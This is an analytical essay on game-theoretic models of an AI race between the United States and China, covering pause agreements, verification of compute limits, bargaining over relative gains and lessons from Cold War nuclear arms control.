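Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a reason to expect some risk to remain after a halt to AI development. Using a powerful AI system is dangerous in itself, and training a stronger one adds to the danger. A halt ends only the danger from training, while the danger from use shrinks as safety research progresses. In Gan's illustrative example, a year of safety research cuts the danger at any given level of AI by about 64 per cent.

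One side might also advance in secret. Computing power continues to grow during a halt, so the later a state broke the agreement, the faster it could catch up. In Gan's example, a rival six months behind would need 12 months to reach a leader that had stopped, but less than six if it began cheating two years into the halt. The leader would then have less time to detect cheating and respond, so both countries would have to spend more on monitoring. After about 19 months, the agreement would no longer be worth the expense. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would remain worthwhile for about 32 months. These durations depend on assumed figures, but both are shorter than the five-year halt proposed by the AI Futures Project, a research group. A halt that long would require cheaper monitoring or faster responses.

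### If the states disagree about the danger

The model assumes that both states know C and that it is the same for both. Real governments have only their own estimates, and the less worried one can determine the outcome. Suppose two states face the conditions in the first row of the table for equal states, and one estimates C at 3 and the other at 1. The second races whatever the first does. The first would pause if the second did, but it won't pause alone when its estimate of C is below 8.9, so both race. If the first state estimated C at 10, it would pause while the second raced, and *Subversion* would occur without any gap in capability.

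The assumed 15 per cent deserves similar scrutiny because it sets both the danger of racing and the speed that a racer gains. If racing carried a 30 per cent risk, an equal state would match a pause once C exceeded 0.6, but would not pause alone until C exceeded 21. At a 5 per cent risk, the thresholds would be 2.9 and 5.2. In the model, then, more dangerous racing makes an agreement easier to keep but makes it harder for either side to go first. The second result depends on the assumption that taking more risk always makes a state faster. It would disappear if a state could take twice the risk and gain no time, which seems possible for something as hard to predict as AI research.

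### If the loser keeps going

The threshold for pausing alone is so high mainly because of the assumption that the race stops when one state succeeds, which means the loser's system can never cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that the loser always finishes its own system too, and that each system built in a race carries a separate 15 per cent risk of loss of control. The chance that at least one state loses control is then about 28 per cent if both race and 15 per cent if one pauses. Pausing alone therefore removes almost half the danger instead of less than a fifth, and the threshold falls from 8.9 to 1.6.

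*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same simplification. Its author notes in the comments that without this simplification, pausing could be the best choice whatever the rival does. The simplification is reasonable if the first superintelligence could stop every later one. But a government that doubts a winner would gain so much power should also doubt that the loser's programme would end, and both doubts favour restraint.

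### Is the perceived cost rising?

Governments act on their beliefs about C, and Roussel and colleagues conclude that the perceived cost is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, and a statement two months later in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined researchers in comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. In a poll the same year, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Governments also responded quickly, with the Biden administration issuing an order on AI safety, 28 countries signing a declaration at a summit in Britain, and several founding AI safety institutes.

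This shows that an idea from the fringe reached governments, but most of the evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and a single poll can't establish a trend. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That July, according to *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026), he declared that America had started the AI race and would win it. Roussel and colleagues themselves mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment, shortly after an October 2025 statement called for prohibiting superintelligence.

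Events in 2026 support their claim better. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back international work on the tools a slowdown would require. But most of these people build or study AI, and the model concerns what governments believe.

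More polls and open letters would not be enough to show that C is rising, because C measures how bad losing control would be relative to the value of a safe win. An official who becomes convinced that superintelligence is coming may grow both more afraid of losing control and more eager to win, leaving C unchanged. Roussel and colleagues would need evidence that the fear is growing faster than the eagerness in both Beijing and Washington, and they don't provide it. Their claim that concern has spread is well supported, but their suggestion that a moratorium may be closer to each state's interest than people assume is still a conjecture.

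### Why other models give different answers

The ancestor of these models is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared as a journal article in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses any level of safety from 0 to 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams (and has nothing to do with the e in the formulas above). If no team knows how capable any of them is, each chooses a safety level of

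μ / (e × number of teams)

up to a maximum of 1, where μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. With two teams and μ at 1, full enmity gives a safety level of 0.5 and therefore an even chance of disaster. Halving the enmity brings full safety. With five teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

In this model, full enmity makes disaster and defeat both worth 0, so bitter enemies always rate them as equally bad. In Roussel and colleagues' model, disaster can be far worse than defeat, so two bitter enemies can both choose complete safety even when a little recklessness would bring a large advantage. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might hate each other so much that they prefer disaster to a rival's success, but they don't analyse this case.

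Katzke and Futerman allow for only one of the four worlds, *Trust*, because they argue that W and C rise together, whereas Roussel and colleagues let them vary separately. On their account, losing control of an AI that could overwhelm every army would be terrible, and the rapid progress needed for such a lead would make losing control more likely. If they are right, a government can't justify racing by pointing to a very high W, because C would be very high too. Katzke and Futerman also count the risk of war, which Roussel and colleagues leave out. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, and including that risk would lower the thresholds for restraint.

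Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, allow for either a prisoner's dilemma or a game of trust. The first state to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one state accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability x, which is below one-half. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c. The states face a prisoner's dilemma when

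(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a state gains by accelerating against a cautious rival. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, this gain is 2.4. A shared loss of 2 therefore leaves both states accelerating, while a shared loss of 3 makes mutual caution stable.

A state never gains by being cautious alone, however large c is. Both states suffer the full loss c as soon as either accelerates, whichever of them wins, so a state can't avoid it by holding back when its rival is reckless. In the Roussel model, by contrast, the danger depends on the winner's own precautions, and a cautious state might still win, so a state can sometimes gain by pausing alone.

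RAND's researchers also consider a version in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and states earn ordinary returns on their AI until it does. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the decision depends mostly on these returns, and cooperation is easier as long as cautious development earns more than hasty development. This advantage weakens as AGI gets closer, so an agreement that was easy to keep for years could become harder to keep.

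Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleakest conclusion, that a larger catastrophe doesn't deter the racers at all. Tan assumes that a race is already under way and that the rival will deploy its AI whatever the other state does. If a state faces the same chance of catastrophe whether or not it holds back, the size of the catastrophe can't affect its choice. The same is true in the RAND model once one side accelerates. The result therefore depends on one state's restraint removing none of the danger. In the Roussel model, restraint removes a little of the danger, or nearly half of it if the loser's system can also escape.

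A model that leaves out the catastrophe can produce a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, a state that slows down for safety always loses security if its rival continues. The multiple resembles Grieco's k, and the formula describes a government that no longer counts the shared loss when it chooses.

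The LessWrong post differs most in what a pause means. If both states pause, nobody builds superintelligence and each gets 0. A state that builds alone is certain to finish first. If building carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state does better to match its rival's pause than to build alone only if catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. The threshold in the Roussel model is 1.6. Making the lone racer certain to win would by itself raise that threshold to 2.3. The rest of the difference arises because a real halt gives up the even chance of a safe win that each state keeps when both only slow down.

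One advantage of a real halt is that neither state can lose the race, so the post's condition for matching a pause doesn't include the harm from defeat. A government that trusted its rival to stop would only have to ask whether winning was worth the danger. Its fear of the rival's victory would matter again if it doubted that the rival would stop, and a high k would still make winning more tempting.

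## Who gains from an agreement to make AI safer?

In most of the models so far, a state chooses between racing and restraint. Real negotiators would have to choose among many kinds of restraint, most of which would hurt one side more than the other. Two governments could therefore agree that losing control of AI would be a catastrophe and still fail to agree on how to prevent it.

### Agreeing on what to avoid

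Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) studies disagreements of this kind in broadcasting, telephone networks, satellites and the radio spectrum. If two countries transmit on the same frequency, their signals interfere with each other, so every government wants some rule to prevent this. But the frequencies can be divided in many ways. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes in which no state can do better without another doing worse, and states that have reached it can only argue about which of these outcomes to choose.

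Krasner found that states often agreed on which outcomes to avoid but not on which they preferred, and that their relative power mostly decided the result. Where power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, as they did over radio broadcasting, the stronger states did as they pleased and no common rules emerged. States did create rules where power was more equal, but new technologies changed who had power, and states argued over the rules again.

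A state that cares only about absolute gains will also push for the terms that suit it best. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states must first bargain over which agreement to adopt and only then worry about enforcing it. In his model, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one, and they hold out until one gives in. If they don't settle at once, the average wait in years is

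(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Each deal divides a benefit worth 1 a year. The difference x − y is how much more a state gets each year from the deal it prefers. The two states lose c₁ and c₂ each year without a deal, and r is their annual discount rate.

Suppose the choice is between a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split, so x − y is 0.2, and each state loses 0.5 a year without a deal. The average wait for a deal is 1.1 years if the discount rate, r, is 10 per cent, and 5.6 years if the states are more patient and r is 2 per cent. Neoliberals expect patient states to cooperate more easily, because they have more to lose from future punishment. In Fearon's model, patience also makes states bargain harder, because they give more weight to the years they will spend under the deal.

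A shared danger shortens the wait. If each state loses 5 a year instead of 0.5, the average waits fall to about two months and 11 months. But the danger lasts as long as the standoff does, and 11 months may be too long if AI is advancing quickly. A deadline can help, as it did in the Kennedy Round of world trade talks, where the key concessions came just before the American negotiators' legal authority ran out in 1967. But nobody knows when it would be too late for an AI agreement.

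Bargaining harder may also hurt the side that does it. Fearon finds that lopsided deals between equally powerful states are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms gains more by breaking them.

He treats relative gains as a separate problem that blocks a deal only when states can't trust each other not to exploit extra gains later and also can't divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance of power. An agreement on AI safety could upset that balance in at least four ways.

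### A pause when one side is six months ahead

Suppose two countries want to stop training more powerful AI systems for a year, and one is six months ahead. If both stop immediately, the leader will still be six months ahead when the pause ends. If they instead cap systems at the leader's present level, the other country can catch up in the first six months. Both versions prevent anyone from building a system stronger than today's best, so fear of such a system gives neither country much reason to prefer one version over the other.

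The terms each side will accept depend on what it expects without a deal. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and thinks its lead would grow to ten months over the year, while the laggard thinks it would shrink to two. Each side then expects to give up four months by agreeing to an immediate stop. Suppose also that each month of lead is worth 1 to the leader and −1 to the laggard, and that both value the added safety equally.

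| Value of safety to each side | Leader accepts a lead of | Laggard accepts a lead of | Terms that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 months or more | 5 months or less | None |
| 4 | 6 months or more | 6 months or less | 6 months |
| 5 | 5 months or more | 7 months or less | 5 to 7 months |
| 8 | 2 months or more | 10 months or less | 2 to 10 months |

Both sides want the safety in every row, but in the first row no deal is acceptable to both. As the danger grows, more deals become acceptable, which also gives the two sides more to argue about. In the last row, the leader can insist on ten months and the laggard on two.

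The leader would probably demand that both sides stop at once, that inspections begin immediately, and that it be allowed to keep using its existing systems. The laggard would want time to catch up first, or access to better chips. It would also want to stop the leader from using its existing AI to design better algorithms during the pause, since the leader could otherwise end the year further ahead than it began.

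The two countries might not agree on the size of the lead. Graylin estimated that the American lead in spring 2026 was two to three months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) puts open-weight models, which anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced systems, depending on the ability. A country could be three months behind in one skill and a year behind in another, so a single stopping date would suit it in some fields and hurt it in others.

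### Computing power and inspections

An equal ceiling on computing power would favour whichever side had better algorithms. Suppose a system's capability equals its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Country A trains with 100 units of computing power at an efficiency of 1, and country B with 25 units at an efficiency of 1.5, so A leads by 100 to 37.5. If both accept a ceiling of 25 units, B leads by 37.5 to 25. If both halve their computing power instead, A still leads by 50 to 18.75. Equal ceilings and equal percentage cuts both sound fair, so each country could make a principled case for the one it preferred.

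The United States has far more computing power than China, so it would have more to lose from an equal ceiling on computing power. It is harder to say whether China has the more efficient algorithms, but a shortage of chips gives its companies a reason to look for them. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model under American export restrictions, as Melanie Sisson points out in *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, a collection of short essays from the Brookings Institution.

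Either kind of limit would need checking, which would expose secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that inspectors who visit a data centre to count its chips could also learn about its hardware, its security systems and their weaknesses. This knowledge would help a state that wanted to sabotage the data centre. Fearon recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American diplomat, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese," because he had a similar worry about nuclear inspections.

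Inspections would probably expose the leader to more theft of ideas, because it has more worth copying. The laggard might be more vulnerable to sabotage, especially if it has only a few large data centres.

Rivals can limit what inspectors see. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. Bengio and colleagues want researchers to develop hardware that would let a state prove it was keeping its commitments without revealing anything else. They list this as a research priority, so negotiators can't yet count on it. A rival that helped design such hardware might also hide a flaw in it and use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

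### When safety research helps the rival

Some methods that make AI safer also make it more capable. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kinds they prefer. The method can make a chatbot less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the chatbot much more useful. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) call this problem "safety-capability entanglement". They add that some safety measures may require advanced AI, so a country might have to share the AI as well as the method.

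A government could worry about sharing even a method that adds nothing to an AI's abilities, because the method would help its rival build controllable AI.

The earlier payoffs (10 for a safe win, 2 for a safe loss and −20 for a catastrophe) show how this could stop a state from sharing. Suppose a state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a race. Its risk of losing control if it wins is 5 per cent, and the risk if its less careful rival wins is 15 per cent. The state could cut the rival's risk to 5 per cent by sharing its safety methods.

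If nothing else changed, the state would share unless its k exceeded 2.75, the point at which it would rather see both countries ruined than come second. But if the methods also sped up the rival, so that the state's own chance of winning fell from 60 to 55 per cent, it would share only if its k were below about 0.46. A state with a k of 1 would then keep the methods secret, even though sharing them would cut the overall risk of catastrophe from 9 to 5 per cent.

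### Which safety work is least likely to help a rival?

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical cooperation would be least risky for rivals such as the United States and China. They considered whether each kind could push forward the most advanced AI, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opening to do harm. They judged verification and protocols less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

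| Area | Main dangers | Ways to reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing power a company used | Inspectors learn secrets, or a rival hides flaws in the tools | Check only agreed facts, and develop the tools in public |
| Protocols, such as common rules for reporting accidents | States push for standards that favour their own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
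| Infrastructure, such as a shared computing centre | A rival uses it to build its own AI or tampers with it | Share software for running tests instead |
| Evaluations of what AI systems can do | Techniques that draw out a system's best performance can also improve it | Test for less sensitive problems, such as biased answers |

The instruction to "think step by step" is an example of the last danger. Evaluators used it to find out how well a model could perform, and developers later built it into some of their products.

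These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation, not the benefits. The safest kinds of cooperation may also be the least useful. Working on protocols together reveals little because protocols record what both sides already know, so by themselves they won't solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence. A method that did solve it would be far more useful to both countries, but each would worry more about what the other might do with it.

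Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic. Their report had over 100 contributors from 13 countries, including researchers at Tsinghua University, Huawei, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that, except where sensitive intellectual property is involved, agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often has "little to no competitive cost". One of their examples is agreeing on the level of risk at which developers should act. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information.

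The comparison with Airbus and Boeing works well for faults that frighten customers away from the whole industry. It works less well for two governments that might one day fight, because safer AI could help one attack the other, a risk that Airbus and Boeing don't face from safer planes.

Cooperation against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI should raise fewer worries about relative gains, since neither government wants them to succeed. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) recommends such cooperation, along with joint risk assessment and more academic exchange. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail, and that steering AI's development may be more feasible than restricting it.

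### Does talking about safety help Beijing?

In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Bill Drexel argues that the United States can lose influence just by emphasising the dangers of AI, and calls its focus on catastrophic risk "counterproductive" because of how other countries see it. Many developing countries want AI for economic growth and doubt that superintelligence threatens them. Some fear that strict safety rules would keep them from making full use of the technology, much as nuclear rules divided the world into haves and have-nots. China has encouraged this fear and can offer them a more hopeful vision. The relative gain is influence over third countries, which China could win even if it never signed an agreement with the United States.

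Drexel also thinks China's weak safety culture is probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk from AI. If so, getting other countries to use American AI instead of Chinese AI might make the world safer than a limited agreement with Beijing would. Drexel recommends continuing to talk about AI safety, but more discreetly, and rates the potential for cooperation on catastrophic risk as "medium-low", which is still higher than for military norms, state surveillance or genetic engineering.

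The point about developing countries is a good one, and Blomquist and colleagues, who include researchers from both China and the United States, also warn that safety requirements could hold back poorer countries. But the proposed remedy covers only part of the problem. If Kenya buys American AI instead of Chinese AI, the systems running in Kenya may be safer, but a laboratory in Shanghai could still lose control of the system it was building. The worse China's safety culture is, the more the United States would gain from improving it. Drexel was writing in April 2025, soon after the Biden administration left office. The Trump administration has talked much more about winning, so American warnings about catastrophe are now less likely to drive other countries towards Beijing.

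Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees a lack of trust as the main obstacle to an agreement. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao considers sweeping agreements unrealistic for now and proposes four smaller steps. Experts from the two countries could compare methods for testing AI safety, agree on what key terms mean, and rehearse how to respond when an AI system fails. The governments could also set up a way to contact each other about AI incidents when nobody is sure who is responsible. Xiao fears that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for an attack and have very little time to discover the error.

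These steps would reveal little and hardly change the balance of power, so concern about relative gains is a poor reason to refuse them. There is also a precedent. David Edelman writes in the Brookings collection that unofficial talks helped prepare the way for the 2024 statement in which the American and Chinese presidents pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

It is unclear whether small steps lead to large ones. The nuclear pledge required neither side to give up much, so it is weak evidence that either would accept a limit that did. Xiao wants to manage risks separately from the competition over capabilities, but that is hard when the same research affects both.

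### Making the gains more even

In the pause example, no deal in the first row of the table is acceptable to both sides, because each is optimistic about what would happen without one. No payment between them can fix that, since whatever one gains the other loses, but better information might. Suppose joint tests persuaded the leader to expect its lead without a deal to be eight months instead of ten, and the laggard to expect that lead to be four months instead of two. They could then agree on any lead from five to seven months. However, joint tests fall under evaluations, one of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider riskier.

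Side payments help when the deal that is easiest to verify is lopsided. Suppose safety is worth 5 to each side and inspectors can verify only a common ceiling, which would eliminate the lead. The leader would end up 5 worse off than it expects to be without a deal, and the laggard 7 better off. If the laggard also makes a concession worth 6 on some other issue, both end up better off by 1. Finding such a concession is the hard part. Lower tariffs might satisfy a leader that wanted its lead for commercial reasons, but not one that wanted it for security. If the leader asked for fewer missiles instead, the two sides would have to negotiate an arms treaty as well.

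Balanced concessions avoid some of this difficulty by trading like for like. For example, the leader might give up part of its lead in exchange for stricter inspections. Fearon suggests that international institutions deserve more attention as places to make such bargains. When states negotiate repeatedly in one place, they set precedents for what counts as a fair split, and walking away becomes more embarrassing.

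Sharing the benefits of AI would make losing the race less frightening. In the earlier example, a state with a k of 1 accepted a 22 per cent risk of catastrophe to race alone. If the winner had to share, so that the payoffs from a safe race were 8 and 4 instead of 10 and 2, the state would accept a risk of only about 12 per cent. Medicines and profits are the easiest benefits to share, but a government that fears domination has other worries. A winner with a decisive advantage could also stop sharing, so a promise to share is most believable when no state can gain such an advantage.

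Limits that tighten in stages reduce the harm from any one broken promise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a plan that begins with verification research and the tracking of AI chips, moves on to voluntary commitments and shared research, and only later reaches a formal agreement. If the leader gave up a six-month lead one month at a time, and the laggard accepted stricter inspections at each step, either could stop after losing a month. But AI could advance faster than the stages do, and agreement to the easy early stages is little evidence of whether either side will accept the more demanding later ones.

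Governments could also make each agreement short. In Fearon's model, states have less reason to hold out over terms that will soon expire, so a six-month pause that both sides had to renew should be easier to negotiate than a permanent one. But a short agreement gives each side less future cooperation to lose by cheating. Both would also have regular chances to leave, and a country whose lead had shrunk would be more tempted to do so than its rival.

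## Did fear of nuclear war overcome rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union?

For more than forty years, the United States and the Soviet Union had a similar pair of fears. Each feared a nuclear war that would have ruined both, and each feared that the other would gain a decisive lead. They failed to agree on controlling atomic energy in 1946, but signed important agreements in 1963, 1968 and 1972. Perhaps they agreed when the danger of nuclear war became vivid to them, or when they found terms that did not change the balance of power between them.

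### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946, ten months after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would take over the most dangerous parts of atomic energy worldwide, including the materials and plants for making bombs. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the advisers who designed this authority wanted it to rely more on doing the work itself than on inspecting national programmes. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would scrap its own bombs only once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

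The plan was meant to prevent an arms race that might end in atomic war. But the two countries did not yet share that danger equally, since the United States had about nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none. The bomb also gave President Truman an advantage in 1945 as he tried to stop Stalin from seizing more territory in East Asia, according to the Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb*. By 1946 American soldiers were going home while Soviet troops stayed in central Europe, and American officials would not give up the bomb without strict controls.

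Moscow feared that the plan would preserve the American monopoly. The Soviet Union would have to stop its bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. If the arrangement then broke down, the Americans would have bombs, or at least the knowledge to make them, and the Soviet Union would have neither.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would ban the bomb first and then discuss how to check that everyone obeyed. Each government asked the other to give up its protection first, so they faced the same commitment problem as states A and B in the earlier example. They also disagreed about who would judge violations. Most UN members were closer to Washington than to Moscow, and the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto in the Security Council.

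Cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, show that both men followed the talks closely. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* says they added a call for international inspection that autumn, after the Americans attacked the Soviet proposals for leaving it out. They may still not have wanted an agreement. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and a reasonable-sounding alternative to Baruch's plan made it harder for Washington to gain politically from its monopoly. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

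Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, a more generous plan than Baruch's would probably have failed too. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, as summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, argue that half-measures would have protected no one, so both countries would have had to cooperate fully. Truman was willing to consider this at first, but found that it would be political suicide, especially after the public learned about Soviet atomic spies. By 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the United States had 200, according to Vaynman and Williams (2005).

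### The hotline and the Partial Test Ban, 1963

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. The United States had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union a little over 3,000, but even a few dozen Soviet warheads could have killed millions of Americans. The crisis sobered the Soviet leaders. Stalin had used disarmament mainly as propaganda, but in 1963 Khrushchev's government told the Chinese Communists that "the atomic bomb does not respect the class principle", as the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* recounts.

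During the crisis, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. In June 1963 the governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, soon known as the hotline. It reduced the danger of a misunderstanding and would not help either side win a war, so neither gave up an advantage over the other by agreeing to it.

A ban on nuclear tests was more difficult. Explosions in the air spread radioactive dust around the world, and scientists had found radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth. But tests also showed whether new weapons worked, so each side feared that a ban would leave it behind, especially if the other cheated. Each country could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. By early 1963 the United States wanted the right to inspect seven suspicious sites a year. Khrushchev suspected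 spying and offered no more than three. In August the two countries and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed them underground.

This episode is especially informative because the same leaders, frightened by the same crisis, considered complete and partial test bans at almost the same time. They signed the partial ban, which needed no inspectors and let both countries keep developing weapons. The American military chiefs supported it on condition that the United States continued a vigorous programme of underground tests. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The American stockpile kept growing until 1967, when it peaked at 31,255 warheads (U.S. Department of Energy, 2024). The treaty did end most of the fallout from American and Soviet tests.

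### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

By 1964 Britain, France and China had nuclear weapons too. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Each new nuclear state could start a war that drew in the superpowers, and would be harder for them to coerce. The two rivals responded with what Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* calls a "tacit partnership", and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965.

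West Germany was the main difficulty. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews, partly to satisfy allies who wanted a say in nuclear decisions. Moscow feared that the fleet would give West Germans access to the bomb, but Washington worried that dropping the plan would weaken the alliance. Washington eventually dropped it and pressed the West Germans hard to sign the treaty, which they did in 1969, as InDepthNews recounts.

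Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share the technology, and the others promised not to acquire weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency would check that civilian nuclear material stayed in civilian use. The nuclear states also promised to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, but accepted no deadline.

Other countries therefore made most of the sacrifices. The NPT preserved an advantage for countries that already had the bomb. The Baruch Plan would at first have done the same, but by the time of the NPT the Soviet Union was one of those countries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the bomb from spreading.

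The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out, and *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the treaty in those years to a white picket fence. It also set no limit on the superpowers' weapons, and the Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 9,000 warheads in 1968 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972

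In the late 1960s the Soviet Union was catching up in long-range missiles, and both countries were working on defences against them. A missile defence can make attacking first more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would leave the victim with 100. A defence that can stop 100 warheads would do little against all 1,000, but it could stop the victim's entire retaliation. Each side would then want more missiles to overcome the other's defence, and in a crisis each would have more reason to fear a surprise attack.

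President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Their summit led to expert talks on missile defence and long-range weapons, as Sharp (2026) recounts in *Three key moments helped build the nuclear order. Time to revisit*. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed formal negotiations until November 1969. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country 100 interceptors at each of two sites, far too few to stop a large attack. The other, an interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

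The freeze left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. The United States could accept the lower number because it had better technology and more long-range bombers, which the agreement didn't cover. Even so, Congress judged the agreement by relative gains, and approved it only with a request, proposed by Senator Henry Jackson, that no future treaty give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union.

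SALT I also did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, and the Soviet Union had not yet tested such a system. In 1970 American negotiators proposed a ban on testing and deploying these missiles, but insisted on inspections that Moscow was almost certain to refuse. Soviet negotiators proposed a ban on producing and deploying them that still allowed tests, so the Soviet Union could catch up. Neither side gave way, and a launcher that had held one warhead could now hold three, or ten on some submarines. A leader and a laggard in AI might disagree in a similar way about when a pause should begin.

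A 1972 U.S. Congress study of the Baruch Plan opened with the hope that the arms race might be nearly over. By 1980 the Soviet Union had more than doubled its long-range warheads, and the United States had added thousands.

### Vivid danger or an untouched balance?

| Episode | How vivid was the danger? | How would the terms affect the balance between the two? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Ten months after Hiroshima | The Soviet Union would stop while the United States still had bombs | No agreement |
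| Hotline, 1963 | Eight months after the Cuban crisis | No effect | Agreement |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Nine months after the Cuban crisis | Little effect, since both could test underground | Agreement |
| NPT, 1968 | Nearly six years after the Cuban crisis | Little effect, since other countries gave up most | Agreement |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | No comparable crisis for nearly ten years | Confirmed a rough balance that already existed | Agreement |

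The fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis explains the 1963 test ban treaty well. But vivid danger doesn't explain why the two countries failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, when photographs of Hiroshima had been widely published. Perhaps leaders have to fear for their own country. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb in 1946, but by 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev both had to imagine losing their own cities. This explanation fits 1946 better, but the most ambitious limits, SALT I and the ABM Treaty, still came in 1972, when relations were fairly calm.

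The balance-of-power explanation fits every row of the table, but this is weak evidence for it. A government seldom signs a treaty that it expects to weaken it, so almost any signed treaty will seem balanced in hindsight. Better evidence comes from what the two governments rejected while they were agreeing to something else. In 1963 they rejected a complete test ban, and in the SALT talks they failed to limit missiles with multiple warheads. The missile case is strong evidence that rivalry limited what they would sign. The test ban is more ambiguous, because they disagreed mainly about inspections, which concerned cheating as much as relative position.

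Rivalry doesn't explain the timing, however. A hotline would not have changed the balance of power in 1955 either, but the two governments set one up only after the Cuban missile crisis. Fear probably made them look harder for an agreement, and rivalry then ruled out many possible terms.

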